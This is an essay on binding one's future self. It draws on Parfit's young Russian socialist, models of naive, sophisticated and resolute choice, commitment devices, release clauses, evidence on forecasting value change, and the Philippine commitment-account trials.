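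Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test to detect irrational opposition to change. Under this test, people who oppose a change in one direction consider a change in the other. If they oppose that too, they should explain why the present level is best. Suppose the young man does not want to become less egalitarian. He could ask whether he would like to become more egalitarian, perhaps enough to give away his books and winter coat as well. If he rejects that too, he should be able to say why his present degree of egalitarianism is about right.

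He might answer that any change would cost him friends, or that he cannot predict where it would lead. Nebel accepts that reasons like these can justify keeping things as they are. He also argues that subjective theories cannot plausibly condemn status quo bias, since people often show it even when they have all the relevant information. An objective theory could even support it in some cases, if we have special reason to preserve valuable things that already exist.

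Philosophers disagree about what that claim rests on. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting versions of conservatism, and argues that the object-affecting version avoids problems with the other two. Without appealing to status quo bias, *Warrants to conserve* (2021) defends a more modest view, on which certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it. If the claim rested only on people's attachment, the young man's ideals would lose it once he stopped being attached to them.

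Cohen's bias is of limited help to the young man. When he is a landowner of fifty, the values he holds then will be the existing ones, and the same bias will favor keeping them if they have any worth. It may also favor keeping the old estate in one piece, though the young man wants to divide it up.

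## Ways to shape or bind a later self's choices

If the young Russian applies these tests and concludes that becoming a contented landowner would corrupt him, he could sign the document, make a private resolution, settle among fellow socialists, or plan around the man he expects to become. Philosophers and economists have compared such methods mainly in cases of temptation, where the unwelcome preference soon passes.

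### One temptation, worked through

Pettigrew's worker would like five minutes on social media. At 1:00 she chooses whether to log on. If she does, she chooses at 1:05 whether to log off or stay on until 1:30. The rankings below are Pettigrew's, and the numbers are only for illustration.

| Outcome | Value to her at 1:00 | Value at 1:05, once she has logged on | Value at 1:31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes online | 10 | 4 | 10 |
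| No time online | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Thirty minutes online | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A *naive* chooser assumes her later self will cooperate. She logs on expecting the outcome she values at 10, but stays for thirty minutes and ends up with the one she values at 0.

A sophisticated chooser foresees this and stays off, which is worth 6 to her. She avoids the worst outcome but falls 4 points short of the best.

Binding adds an earlier choice. At 12:59 she can install an app that will log her off after five minutes. If installing it takes away 1 point, she ends up with 9, which is more than the 6 she would get by staying off. She should install it as long as doing so takes away fewer than 4 points. This is still sophisticated choice, since someone who did not foresee the thirty minutes would see no use for the app. The table leaves out that the app will cut her off even if a friend writes at 1:04 with urgent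 news.

A resolute chooser logs on, leaves at 1:05 and gets the full 10 without paying for anything. But leaving means giving up 6 points by her preferences at 1:05, and she may fail to do it. If her chance of keeping the resolution is *p*, logging on is worth 10*p* to her at 1:00, which is better than staying off only if *p* is above 60 percent and better than using the app only if *p* is above 90 percent. Someone who overestimates her willpower may therefore log on when another option would be better, and can do worse than someone who knows she has none.

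### What foresight can and cannot do

People restricted their own later choices long before anyone had a theory of it. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, although a larger stock for the home would have been cheaper. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the economist Robert Strotz was the first theorist to trace the need for such commitments to a basic inconsistency in people's preferences over time.

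In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagines someone planning how to divide a fixed stock of consumption over her life, who gives future pleasures less weight the further away they are. He asks whether she will keep to her plan when she reviews it later, even if everything has gone as she expected.

In general, she will do so only if each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Suppose each year counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. Then in 1956, a pleasure in 1958 counts for 90 percent as much as one in 1957, and this is still true when 1957 arrives. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which wanted on Monday to wait but took the smaller reward on Tuesday, did not discount this way. Someone who discounts as it did will keep spending more than she planned.

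Strotz calls someone who never notices this pattern a spendthrift. Someone who does notice it can bind herself, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

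Peter Hammond's "Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice" (1976) applies the contrast between naive and sophisticated choice to a potential addict. She would most like to try a drug and then stop. Her second choice is never to try it, and her last is to become addicted. But she knows that once she has tried it, she will want to continue. Her choices have the same structure as the worker's, except that she may never return to her original ranking.

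Foreseeing one's own present bias can also backfire. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies people who weight present costs and rewards *b* times as heavily as future ones. When the goal is to minimize costs, a sophisticated planner, who foresees this bias, never incurs more than *b* times the minimum, whereas a naive planner, who doesn't, can incur exponentially more as the task gets larger. When the goal is to collect rewards, the naive planner always gets at least 1/*b* of the best possible total, but the sophisticated one may get only a tiny fraction of it.

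A small example shows why. Suppose a woman can collect a bonus once, on any day from Monday to Thursday, and it grows each day from $100 to $150, $225 and then $340. She values money she can have today at twice its amount. If she is naive, she waits on Monday and Tuesday because she expects to hold out for the $340, but on Wednesday the $225 feels like $450 and she takes it. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in on Wednesday. On Tuesday she would therefore compare $150 now, which would feel like $300, with $225 on Wednesday, and take the $150. She foresees that too, so on Monday she compares $100, which feels like $200, with $150 on Tuesday, and takes the $100.

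Now suppose she can arrange beforehand that nobody will pay her on Wednesday. She would then wait on Tuesday, because $340 beats $300, and on Monday for the same reason. Removing one option raises her bonus from $100 to $340. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, in any such problem, removing a small fraction of the available steps can greatly improve the worst result a sophisticated planner might get.

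### Keeping a resolution

Resolute choice would make the app unnecessary, but it is not obviously rational. At 1:05 the worker wants to stay online, and it is unclear why what she wanted five minutes earlier should outweigh that.

Pettigrew describes two proposals. The first, which he attributes to David Gauthier, is to adopt a plan only if it will seem best at every time it covers. The worker has no such plan, since logging on briefly seems best at 1:00 but not at 1:05. The second, Edward McClennen's, is to adopt whichever plan would best satisfy one's preferences at the start, and then carry it out. This lets her log on for five minutes, but it needs a defense of keeping to the plan at 1:05, when it no longer seems best.

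The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports that Gauthier and McClennen both defend resoluteness, or sticking to one's plans, by judging ways of deliberating instead of single acts. Someone who always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than someone who sticks to plans. They apply this even to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a person $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She would be paid before it is time to drink and could keep the money even if she didn't drink. By then drinking would gain her nothing, so if she expects to act sensibly, it is hard to see how she can form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen think she should form it and then drink, which many philosophers find absurd.

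Michael Bratman's condition for a stable intention distinguishes the two cases. As Hinchman (2010) states it in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, the person must expect not to regret following through, and to regret failing to. The worker meets this condition, because at 1:31 she will be glad if she left at 1:05 and sorry if she stayed. The toxin drinker does not, because she will be sorry if she drinks and relieved if she doesn't.

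Hinchman thinks the condition is too permissive. Suppose the toxin drinker also has to prepare an important lecture, and reopening the question in the morning would be worse for her than a day's illness. She will then be glad if she drinks without reconsidering, and regret it if she reconsiders. The condition now allows her to intend to drink, but Hinchman thinks she still can't, because her lack of regret would be unrelated to any reason for drinking. In his view, someone who carries out an intention trusts the earlier self who did the thinking, and to form the intention she has to expect that trust to be reasonable.

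Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) also focuses on reconsideration. Holton describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. He argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider the resolution, even if reconsidering would rationally lead her to change her mind. On this view, the worker should leave at 1:05 without weighing the matter again, because she already knew at 1:00 that she would want to stay.

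A person may not need a resolution to stop a distraction in time. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, consider someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never prevents her from finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. They argue that reason requires her only to stop in time, whether or not she had planned when to stop. If she stops caring about the memo, however, it no longer gives her a reason to stop browsing.

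### The dead hand of the past

Pettigrew objects to McClennen's rule, doubting that "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control over later choices. Suppose an eighteen-year-old could adopt a plan for her whole life. She would choose the one that best satisfied her preferences at eighteen, and the rule would then make it irrational for her to act on any new preference that conflicted with the plan.

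One reply is that a good plan includes conditions. A sensible eighteen-year-old who planned to become a violinist would allow herself to quit if she hurt her hand or came to hate practicing. This deals with new information and new tastes, but she still chooses the conditions according to her present values. The young Russian's plan might let him keep the land if gifts of land turned out to cause famine. It would not let him keep it just because he had stopped being a socialist, so the plan still binds him just as tightly if his ideals change.

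Bratman can weaken the plan's hold by appealing to regret. If the violinist will wish at forty, and keep wishing, that she had dropped the plan, his condition no longer supports keeping to it. However, this gives later attitudes much of the authority that the plan was supposed to have, and people can be glad of a choice for reasons that don't show it was right. Bratman partly allows for this second problem, since he accepts that regret can be misguided.

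Holton and Hinchman have a better answer. On their views, a resolution only gives a person reason not to reopen a question without good cause, and does not require her to obey old preferences. At 1:05 the worker has learned nothing she did not foresee at 1:00, whereas by forty the violinist has learned a great deal about music and herself. Hinchman adds that a person who forms an intention trusts her later self to reconsider it only when that is reasonable. However, people who want to break a resolution are good at finding cause to reconsider it.

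### When the new values last

Economists have mostly studied people who waver. Shefrin (2025) notes that by changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, as procrastinators do. The worker's case looks different if she still prefers the thirty minutes at 1:31 and will for the rest of her life. Her forecast at 1:00 is the same and the app works just as well, but she will never again be glad she installed it.

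A resolution alone becomes much weaker. By Bratman's condition, the young Russian cannot count on a plan to give the land away at fifty, because the landowner he becomes will regret carrying it out and will not regret dropping it. On Hinchman's view, he may be unable even to form the intention if he expects to have good reason to reconsider by then. This helps explain why he goes to a lawyer for a legal document, which, unlike a resolution, can take effect without the landowner's cooperation.

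He also cannot use the usual defense of binding, that the later self will be grateful. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands what is happening and begs them to stop. Afterward he shows no sign of resenting them, and nobody doubts that they did right.

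In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling imagines a man who suffers severe pain for thirty minutes but can end it after the first five by hitting a button. If he does, the process starts again the next day, and this continues until he endures the full thirty minutes. Schelling says that a friend who had the chance would disconnect the button, and that he himself would thank the friend afterward.

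Even in temporary cases, gratitude does not always settle the question. As a boy, Schelling wanted to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration, so he went to bed with one blanket too few. Every night he woke up cold and cursed his earlier self for removing the blanket, but the next evening, when he was warm, he removed it again. He never found out whether both selves would have been glad in the end. When he later writes about people who refuse to get out of bed, Schelling notes that he is not impartial, because he writes only when he is awake.

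However, the landowner may object every day for thirty years, so the young man needs a defense that does not depend on the landowner's thanks. He might try several.

The young man could say that he is far enough from the temptation to judge fairly, since he has no estate to enjoy yet. Strotz trusts people to decide how much to save and spend for the rest of their lives, provided the plan starts a couple of years from now, so that no immediate pleasure is at stake. But the young man's distance also leaves him ignorant of what running an estate involves, and he is still close to the student friends whose approval he wants.

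A stronger defense is that other people have a stake in the outcome. If the peasants have a claim to the land, the document protects them much as a contract protects a buyer, and a seller cannot escape a contract just by changing his mind. It then doesn't matter whether the landowner is grateful. But this defense requires an argument that the peasants have such a claim, and it does not apply to Nagel's young man, whose turn toward security and status need not harm anyone.

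The young man could also appeal to how the change will come about. If he expects flattery to win him over, he may be protecting the landowner from something the landowner would also object to if he noticed it. This argument is easier to defend to a conservative, but it only justifies guarding against flattery, not deciding twenty-five years in advance what will happen to the land.

### The means and how people evade them

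A later self is as intelligent as the earlier one and often knows exactly what the earlier one did. Schelling observes that the supposedly weak "flesh" can be very ingenious at getting around the "spirit." Any method of binding therefore has to work even if the later self tries to defeat it.

The most direct method is to remove options. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, suggests keeping liquor out of the house, ordering a hotel room without a television and throwing one's car keys into the darkness. People usually get around such measures by finding another supplier. Schelling guesses that most smokers would vote to put cigarettes reliably beyond their own reach, but he expects that under a real ban many of them would buy on the black market, even though they had wished there would be none. The landowner could look for a flaw in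 the document, strip the estate of its timber before the transfer, or use his other money to buy land elsewhere.

Attaching a penalty to an option leaves it open but makes it less attractive. Schelling's example is a smoker who must pay $100 to a political candidate he despises if he smokes without giving a day's notice. Someone saving for retirement can choose an account with a heavy penalty for early withdrawal, or promise a friend to make regular deposits. A person can evade a penalty by hiding the offense, or accept it if he wants the thing enough. By the figures used earlier, the landowner values keeping the estate 80 points more than giving it away, so a penalty of less than 80 points will fail.

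A lasting change in values can also weaken a penalty, because the later self's values determine how much it hurts. The young man might pledge a large sum to a monarchist league if he keeps the land, but at fifty he may be happy to support the league. A promise likewise deters him only as long as he cares about keeping promises. He would do better to choose a penalty that a socialist and a landowner would both dislike, such as having to pay a personal enemy.

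He can also hand the decision to someone else instead of arranging penalties. A drinker gives a friend his car keys, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast, and the Russian relies on his wife. Unlike an app, a helper can respond to events nobody foresaw. But the later self can plead with the helper, deceive her or look for a more obliging one. His pleas also come from the same person who gave the instructions, and Schelling asks how a friend can tell whether a change of mind is "the moment of truth or the moment of derangement." The helper may change too over decades. If the Russian's wife grows fond of the house, she may be glad to release him.

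Habits and company work earlier, by shaping what the person will come to want. Schelling recommends exercising with a partner and shopping for food right after breakfast. Strotz believes that parents and social pressure teach most people to plan consistently, and that in some cases this training changes their tastes so thoroughly that they never need to bind themselves. To avoid becoming a resentful landowner who has to be restrained, the young man could live among the peasants and keep friends who would notice if his values began to change.

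Friends can lose their ideals together, however, and a man who is losing his can gradually stop seeing the friends who remind him of them. This can happen without his intending it, since an estate brings new neighbors and dinner invitations. Relying on friends also protects bad values as well as good ones. The zealot's comrades helped keep him a zealot, and he mellowed partly by spending time with other people.

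The young man can also set rules for how his later self will deliberate while leaving the decision open. Schelling suggests rules that require notice before a relapse and allow the person to withdraw it, so that a craving has to last through the whole delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a retirement plan that a worker can leave only with a month's notice. The document might require the landowner to wait a year, write an answer to his younger self's best argument, and consult the peasants before he could keep the land. This approach suits a young man who fears flattery more than being wrong about property.

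Delay alone is weak protection against a lasting change. A craving may pass in an hour, but a landowner who has been comfortable for twenty years can easily wait another year. He can also routinely give notice every January, copy out reasons his steward drafted, and listen politely to the peasants without considering what they say. If the young man appoints someone to reject insincere answers, that person will in effect decide what happens to the land.

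## How tightly to bind when one may be wrong

How tightly the young Russian should bind himself depends on how likely his values are to change and on whether the change would be an improvement. Psychologists have a fair amount of evidence on how much people change and how well they predict their own changes, but much less on whether people change for the better.

### How well people foresee change

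In a study from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. They were randomly assigned to also give either the ratings they would have given ten years earlier or the ratings they expected to give ten years later. People expected their values to change less over the next decade than people ten years older reported theirs had changed over the past decade. The gap shrank with age but remained among people fifty and over.

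People also predicted less change than others remembered in personality (7,519 people) and in preferences such as a favorite kind of music (7,130 people). The gap was widest for values. The standardized regression coefficient for predicting rather than remembering was −0.46 for values, −0.19 for preferences and −0.14 for personality.

It also affected what people said they would pay. In a study of 170 adults, some said they would pay $129 on average for a concert in ten years by their current favorite band. Others said they would pay only $80 for a concert in the next week by their favorite band from ten years ago.

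Most of these comparisons rely on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the claim would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did have such data for personality, from 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about nine years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, present and remembered personality scored 0.51, and present and predicted personality scored 0.65. People therefore remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

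Even this comparison may exaggerate the error. Test answers vary with mood and attention, so two tests taken years apart will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. Someone who rates her present and future self in one sitting avoids most of that noise. The researchers also had no data on how much people's values actually changed, which is what matters most to the Russian.

A later dispute was about what counts as a good forecast. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, used the same American survey, in which 2,390 people predicted how satisfied with life they would be in ten years and rated their satisfaction again nine years later. Ignoring direction, they predicted an average change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and experienced a change of 0.97, which fits the illusion. But people in their thirties, forties and fifties had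 expected too much improvement, and people in their seventies too much decline. Someone who expects to rise from 7 to 8 and instead falls to 6 has predicted the right amount of change but is off by two points. Among individuals, 36 percent had expected too little change, 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent had expected too much.

Life satisfaction is not a value, but the direction of change matters to the young Russian too. If he knows only that he will change a great deal, he cannot tell whether to guard against becoming a landowner or a zealot.

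Moral judgments can also vary within days. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person made 60 choices per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. Much of this is probably noise. But some participants also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues want to know which judgments an AI system should learn from. They conclude that people's choices alone do not show why their preferences changed, and anyone watching the Russian for signs of corruption would have the same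 difficulty.

People who know their tastes will change still tend to underestimate how much. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call this *projection bias* in "Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility" (2003). They draw on an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack for the following week. Among workers who would get the snack at a time of day when people are usually hungry, 78 percent of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56 percent of those who had recently eaten.

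In their model, a person's forecast mixes the tastes she will really have with those she has now. Suppose present tastes make up 40 percent of the young Russian's forecast. He will expect the landowner to value keeping the land at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 and giving it away at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52. He might then think a 10-point penalty for keeping the land would be enough to deter the landowner, who will in fact prefer keeping it by 80 points.

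People also tend to enter settings that already suit them. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2014) followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three studies, people's values fitted the new setting early on. Values adjusted to the setting most clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways. Pettigrew's free spirit who joins the police may therefore be unusual, since most recruits start with values closer to those of the police. The Russian may have more in common with the migrants, because he did not choose his inheritance for its fit with his values, and it will change his income, home and neighbors together.

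All this gives him some reason to think that 60 percent is too low. But the averaging calculation showed that raising the figure would hardly affect his decision, whereas his view of whether the change would be good could reverse it.

### The chance that the change is an improvement

Let *q* be the chance that, if the young man's values change, the change is an improvement. If it is, he should judge the document by his later values, and signing is worse by 53 points. If it is a corruption, he should judge by his present values, and signing is better by 55 points. The expected advantage of signing is

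55(1 − *q*) − 53*q* = 55 − 108*q*.

This is zero when *q* is 55/108, so he should sign if *q* is below about 0.51. At 0.3, signing is better by 22.6 points, and at 0.7 it is worse by 20.6.

The formula is Pettigrew's weighted sum over selves, with 1 − *q* as the weight on present values. Here, however, the weights reflect the young man's uncertainty about which values are right, which philosophers call *moral uncertainty*, rather than a fair division of the decision among his selves. *q* should therefore respond to evidence. He should lower it if he learns that most heirs lose their ideals after years of flattery, and raise it if he learns that they usually lose them after seeing gifts of land end in famine. Neither discovery would obviously change what he owes his later self.

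This reading also makes it easier to deal with a later self who enjoys floggings. The young man is almost certain that cruelty is not an improvement, so he can set *q* close to zero for that change and needs no separate rule excluding vile values. But a term with a small probability can still dominate the sum, just as one with a small weight could.

The young man may doubt that points on the two scales are comparable, as they still have to be. He might think that if the socialists are right, families will go hungry without the land, but if the landowners are right, he will have given up only a comfortable house and a family tradition. If he counts each of the landowner's points at half the value of his own, the advantage of signing becomes 55(1 − *q*) − 26.5*q*, and the break-even point rises to about 0.67.

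The approach does not suit every change, either. If he will merely come to prefer country life to city life, neither taste is better than the other, so there is nothing for *q* to measure and he would still need weights like Pettigrew's. But he can use *q* for changes of moral belief even if he is not a realist. A subjectivist might read it as the chance that he would accept the new values if he knew the facts and thought clearly.

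The young man can be a convinced socialist and still set *q* at one half. Parfit argued that someone who expects to change his mind for good reasons has in effect changed it already, but the young man is not certain that he will change, and changing would itself be evidence about who is right. Suppose he thinks the landowners have a 50 percent chance of being right if he comes to agree with them, and a 10 percent chance if he does not. Since he is 60 percent likely to change, his overall confidence in their view is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. He can therefore think the socialists are probably right and still be close to indifferent about signing.

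### A judge who can release him

So far he can only sign or not sign. He might instead add a *release clause*, a term that lets a commitment be undone under stated conditions or by a named judge. Suppose the judge decides correctly with probability *r*, both when the change is a corruption and when it is an improvement.

Suppose the young man's values do change and *q* is 0.3. If he has bound himself outright, the peasants get the land. That outcome is worth 95 if the change is a corruption and 15 if it is an improvement, so its expected value is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 15 = 71. If he has left the matter open, he keeps the land. That outcome is worth 0 if the change is a corruption and 100 if it is an improvement, so its expected value is 30.

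With a release clause, the result also depends on the judge:

| | Judge decides correctly | Judge makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The change is a corruption | Refuses release: 95 | Grants release: −5 |
| The change is an improvement | Grants release: 95 | Refuses release: 15 |

The −5 is the cost of signing a document that then fails to protect the peasants. The expected value is

0.7[95*r* − 5(1 − *r*)] + 0.3[95*r* + 15(1 − *r*)] = 94*r* + 1.

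This is more than 71 when *r* is above 70/94, or about 0.74. A judge who is right two times out of three is much better than no document, but he makes the document worse.

How good the judge must be depends on *q*:

| Chance that the change is an improvement | Outright binding | Leaving it open | Release clause | The clause is best if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87 | 10 | 98*r* − 3 | 0.92 |
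| 0.3 | 71 | 30 | 94*r* + 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 50 | 90*r* + 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 39 | 70 | 86*r* + 9 | 0.71 |

A judge is most useful when the young man is most unsure. If he is nearly certain that the change would be a corruption, only an excellent judge is worth the risk. At 0.7 the standard for the judge rises again, because the clause then has to do better than leaving the decision to the landowner.

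Real judges may be better at refusing than at releasing, or the reverse. When *q* is 0.3, the clause is worth 76 with a strict judge who refuses 90 percent of the time when she should and releases only 50 percent of the time when she should. It is worth about 58 if those rates are swapped. The young man should therefore prefer someone who is hard but not impossible to persuade. In Parfit's story the wife has promised always to refuse, so her power to consent adds nothing and the document binds him outright.

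Anyone's *r* is difficult to know in advance. Past episodes may help a doctor decide whether to honor a psychiatric patient's earlier instructions, but the Russian will lose his ideals only once. People who disagree about land will also disagree about whether a judge has decided correctly. The Russian could reduce this problem by asking the judge a narrower question, such as whether earlier gifts of land in the province led to famine. The judge would then be more reliable, but the clause would not allow for any improvement the Russian had failed to imagine.

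### Commitment against flexibility

Economists study a similar trade-off by asking which menu a person would choose today if her later self will pick an item from it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people for whom a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu made from it. Someone who doesn't know whether she will want fish or meat next week would rather book a restaurant that serves both. In the form given by the economist Sadowski, such a person values a menu *A* at

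V(*A*) = Σ μ(*s*) × max *u*ₛ(*x*).

Each *s* is a set of tastes she might have later, μ(*s*) is the weight she gives that set, and *u*ₛ(*x*) is how much she would value item *x* with those tastes. The maximum is over the items on the menu. If she is equally likely to want fish or meat, and each is worth 10 when she wants it and 4 when she does not, a menu with both is worth 10 and a menu with only one is worth 7.

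In this formula, a person chooses an item and judges it by the same tastes, so removing an item from the menu can never help. The young Russian does not fit, because he prefers a future in which he cannot keep the land. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer commitment.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, then asked how far to restrict a later self who is biased but also knows something the earlier self could not. In their main example, a person divides her money between spending now, *c*, and saving to spend later, *k*. Her need for money now is θ, which she learns only when she chooses and which nobody else can verify. Beforehand, she wants to maximize θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the value of spending now and later.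 When she chooses, she maximizes θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), where β is less than 1. Both selves agree on how much her present need matters, but the later one gives the future too little weight.

Because outsiders cannot verify her need, she cannot write a contract that specifies the right amount to save in each case. She has to decide which options to leave open instead. One simple choice is a floor, which requires her to save at least a certain amount and lets her choose any amount above that.

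An example shows what a floor does. Suppose she has $100, her need is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, β is 0.8, and both *U* and *W* are logarithms. By the formulas in the paper, the best floor is about $44:

| Need for money now | Earlier self would save | Later self would save if free | Saved with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $67 | $62 | $62 |
| 1 | $50 | $44 | $44 |
| 1.5 | $40 | $35 | $44 |

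A later self with a need of 1.2 spends what her earlier self would want her to spend at a need of 1.5, because 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. Above 1.2, she wants to spend more than even the greatest possible emergency could justify, so there is no reason to let her. The best savings floor already binds at a need of 1, because a lower floor would also let her overspend when her need was higher. It makes her save slightly too much in the worst emergency, but this does less harm than the overspending it prevents.

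Amador and colleagues prove that a floor is always part of the best rule when needs vary continuously and have an upper limit. The floor is the whole of the best rule if and only if

*F*(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ)

never falls as θ rises toward the point where the floor binds. Here *F*(θ) is the chance that the need is θ or less, and *f*(θ) is the density, which shows how likely needs close to θ are. Roughly, greater needs must not become rarer too quickly. With β at 0.8, a need 1 percent greater can be at most about 6 percent less likely. The weaker the bias, the easier it is to meet the condition. If it fails, she can do better by also ruling out some amounts above the floor, since most of the people who would have chosen those amounts then save more.

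The young Russian could set a floor too, by irrevocably giving away the amount of land he thinks no later discovery could justify keeping and letting the landowner decide about the rest. This works best if the first part of a gift does the most good. Suppose that giving away half the land is worth 70 by his present values, and keeping half is worth 75 by the landowner's. Suppose also that his values do change, and that the document still reduces the value of either gift by 5. If *q* is 0.5, giving half is worth 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 70 = 67.5, while giving everything is worth 55 and leaving the matter open 50. If *q* is 0.3, giving half is worth 66.5, which is less than giving everything, so he should still bind himself to do that.

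The Russian's case differs from the saver's because he does not know whether the landowner's new outlook is a bias at all. The saver's earlier self knows that her later self is biased and by how much, so she has to leave room only for information about her needs.

### What people do when offered a commitment

Amador and colleagues point out that a saver can set her own floor by putting money in an account she cannot withdraw from until later. In "Tying Odysseus to the Mast" (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested such an account with a bank in the Philippines. Customers chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, so customers had no reason to choose it other than the restriction.

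The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28 percent) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested they were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to accept. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group, even though most of those offered it had declined.

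In "Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is" (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher commitment with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers put money into an account for six months, then got it back if they passed a urine test for nicotine and lost it to charity if they failed. Only 11 percent of those offered the account signed up. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. If the offer helped only those who signed up, that is about 27 additional successes per 100 of them. The difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, when the smokers no longer had money at stake.

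These trials show that some people will pay for restrictions, or accept them for nothing in return, and that the restrictions can work. Low take-up is harder to interpret, because the people who refused may have trusted their willpower, wanted to keep their money available, or not expected to be tempted. The trials also don't show that the people who signed chose the right degree of restriction, since a smoker who signs and fails to quit loses her deposit and still smokes.

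The two trials provide even less guidance about lasting changes in values, because both lasted about a year and most of the participants probably wanted to save or quit throughout. The smoking result does suggest that a temporary restriction can change what people do after it ends. If that is also true of ideals, the young man might protect his socialism better by giving away a few farms now and working with the families who receive them than by signing a document that takes effect when he is fifty.

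The Philippine savings account also had a release clause. Customers could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, with documents to prove it. The bank did not have to decide whether anyone's values had improved. A customer who stopped wanting what she was saving for had no grounds for release. But unlike the landowner, who will not get his estate back, she could spend the money on whatever she now preferred once she reached her date or her target.

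## When the later self objects

The Russian's wife has to listen to the objection, whereas the Philippine bank never had to hear a customer explain why she no longer wanted to save. Her husband, now middle-aged, asks her to consent to revoking the document. She reminds him that she promised to refuse, and he answers that he releases her from the promise.

Most people think that whoever receives a promise can cancel it, as long as he is of sound mind, even if the promise was to ignore his later requests. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

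The wife sees nothing wrong with her husband's judgment, so she cannot refuse on that ground. Parfit thinks she can still believe that he cannot release her from the promise, but only if she believes he is, in some sense, not the man she made it to.

### A promise to a man who is gone

On Parfit's view, no deep further fact makes someone the same person throughout life. Memories, intentions and character traits connect the parts of a life, and these connections can be strong or weak. He compares people to nations, whose history we sometimes divide into periods, such as Imperial and Soviet Russia. Similarly, when someone's character or convictions change greatly, we can speak of an earlier and a later self.

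Parfit thinks weak connections between a person's earlier and later selves matter morally. Suppose a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. He may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him to the young man who did it. Weak connections can also make a promise less binding on the person who made it.

The person who receives a promise can get around this by asking for help for herself "and all my later selves." The maker cannot so easily promise on behalf of all *his* later selves, since plausibly a person can bind only his present self.

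The wife made her promise to the young socialist. On this way of thinking, only he could release her, and he ceased to exist when his ideals faded. She is like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children. She may feel that she has obligations to two different men, and that doing what her husband asks would betray the one she married.

This may seem too convenient, since a bank robber could claim that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. Parfit replies that the robber would be insincere, and other people would know it. The wife believes that the man she loved is gone because that seems to her the truest description of what has happened, not because she chooses to believe it.

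Beck argues that Parfit applies his view to the husband and forgets to apply it elsewhere. If people can bind only their present selves, the document should not bind the landowner either. Parfit could answer that giving property away is different from making a promise, but the young man does not yet own the estates.

The wife has also lived through those twenty years. If she is a new self too, her earlier self's promise does not bind her. More likely, each of them has partly changed. Her husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and character traits. She then keeps some of her obligation, and he keeps some of his right to release her from it. Beck says no one knows whether these cancel out.

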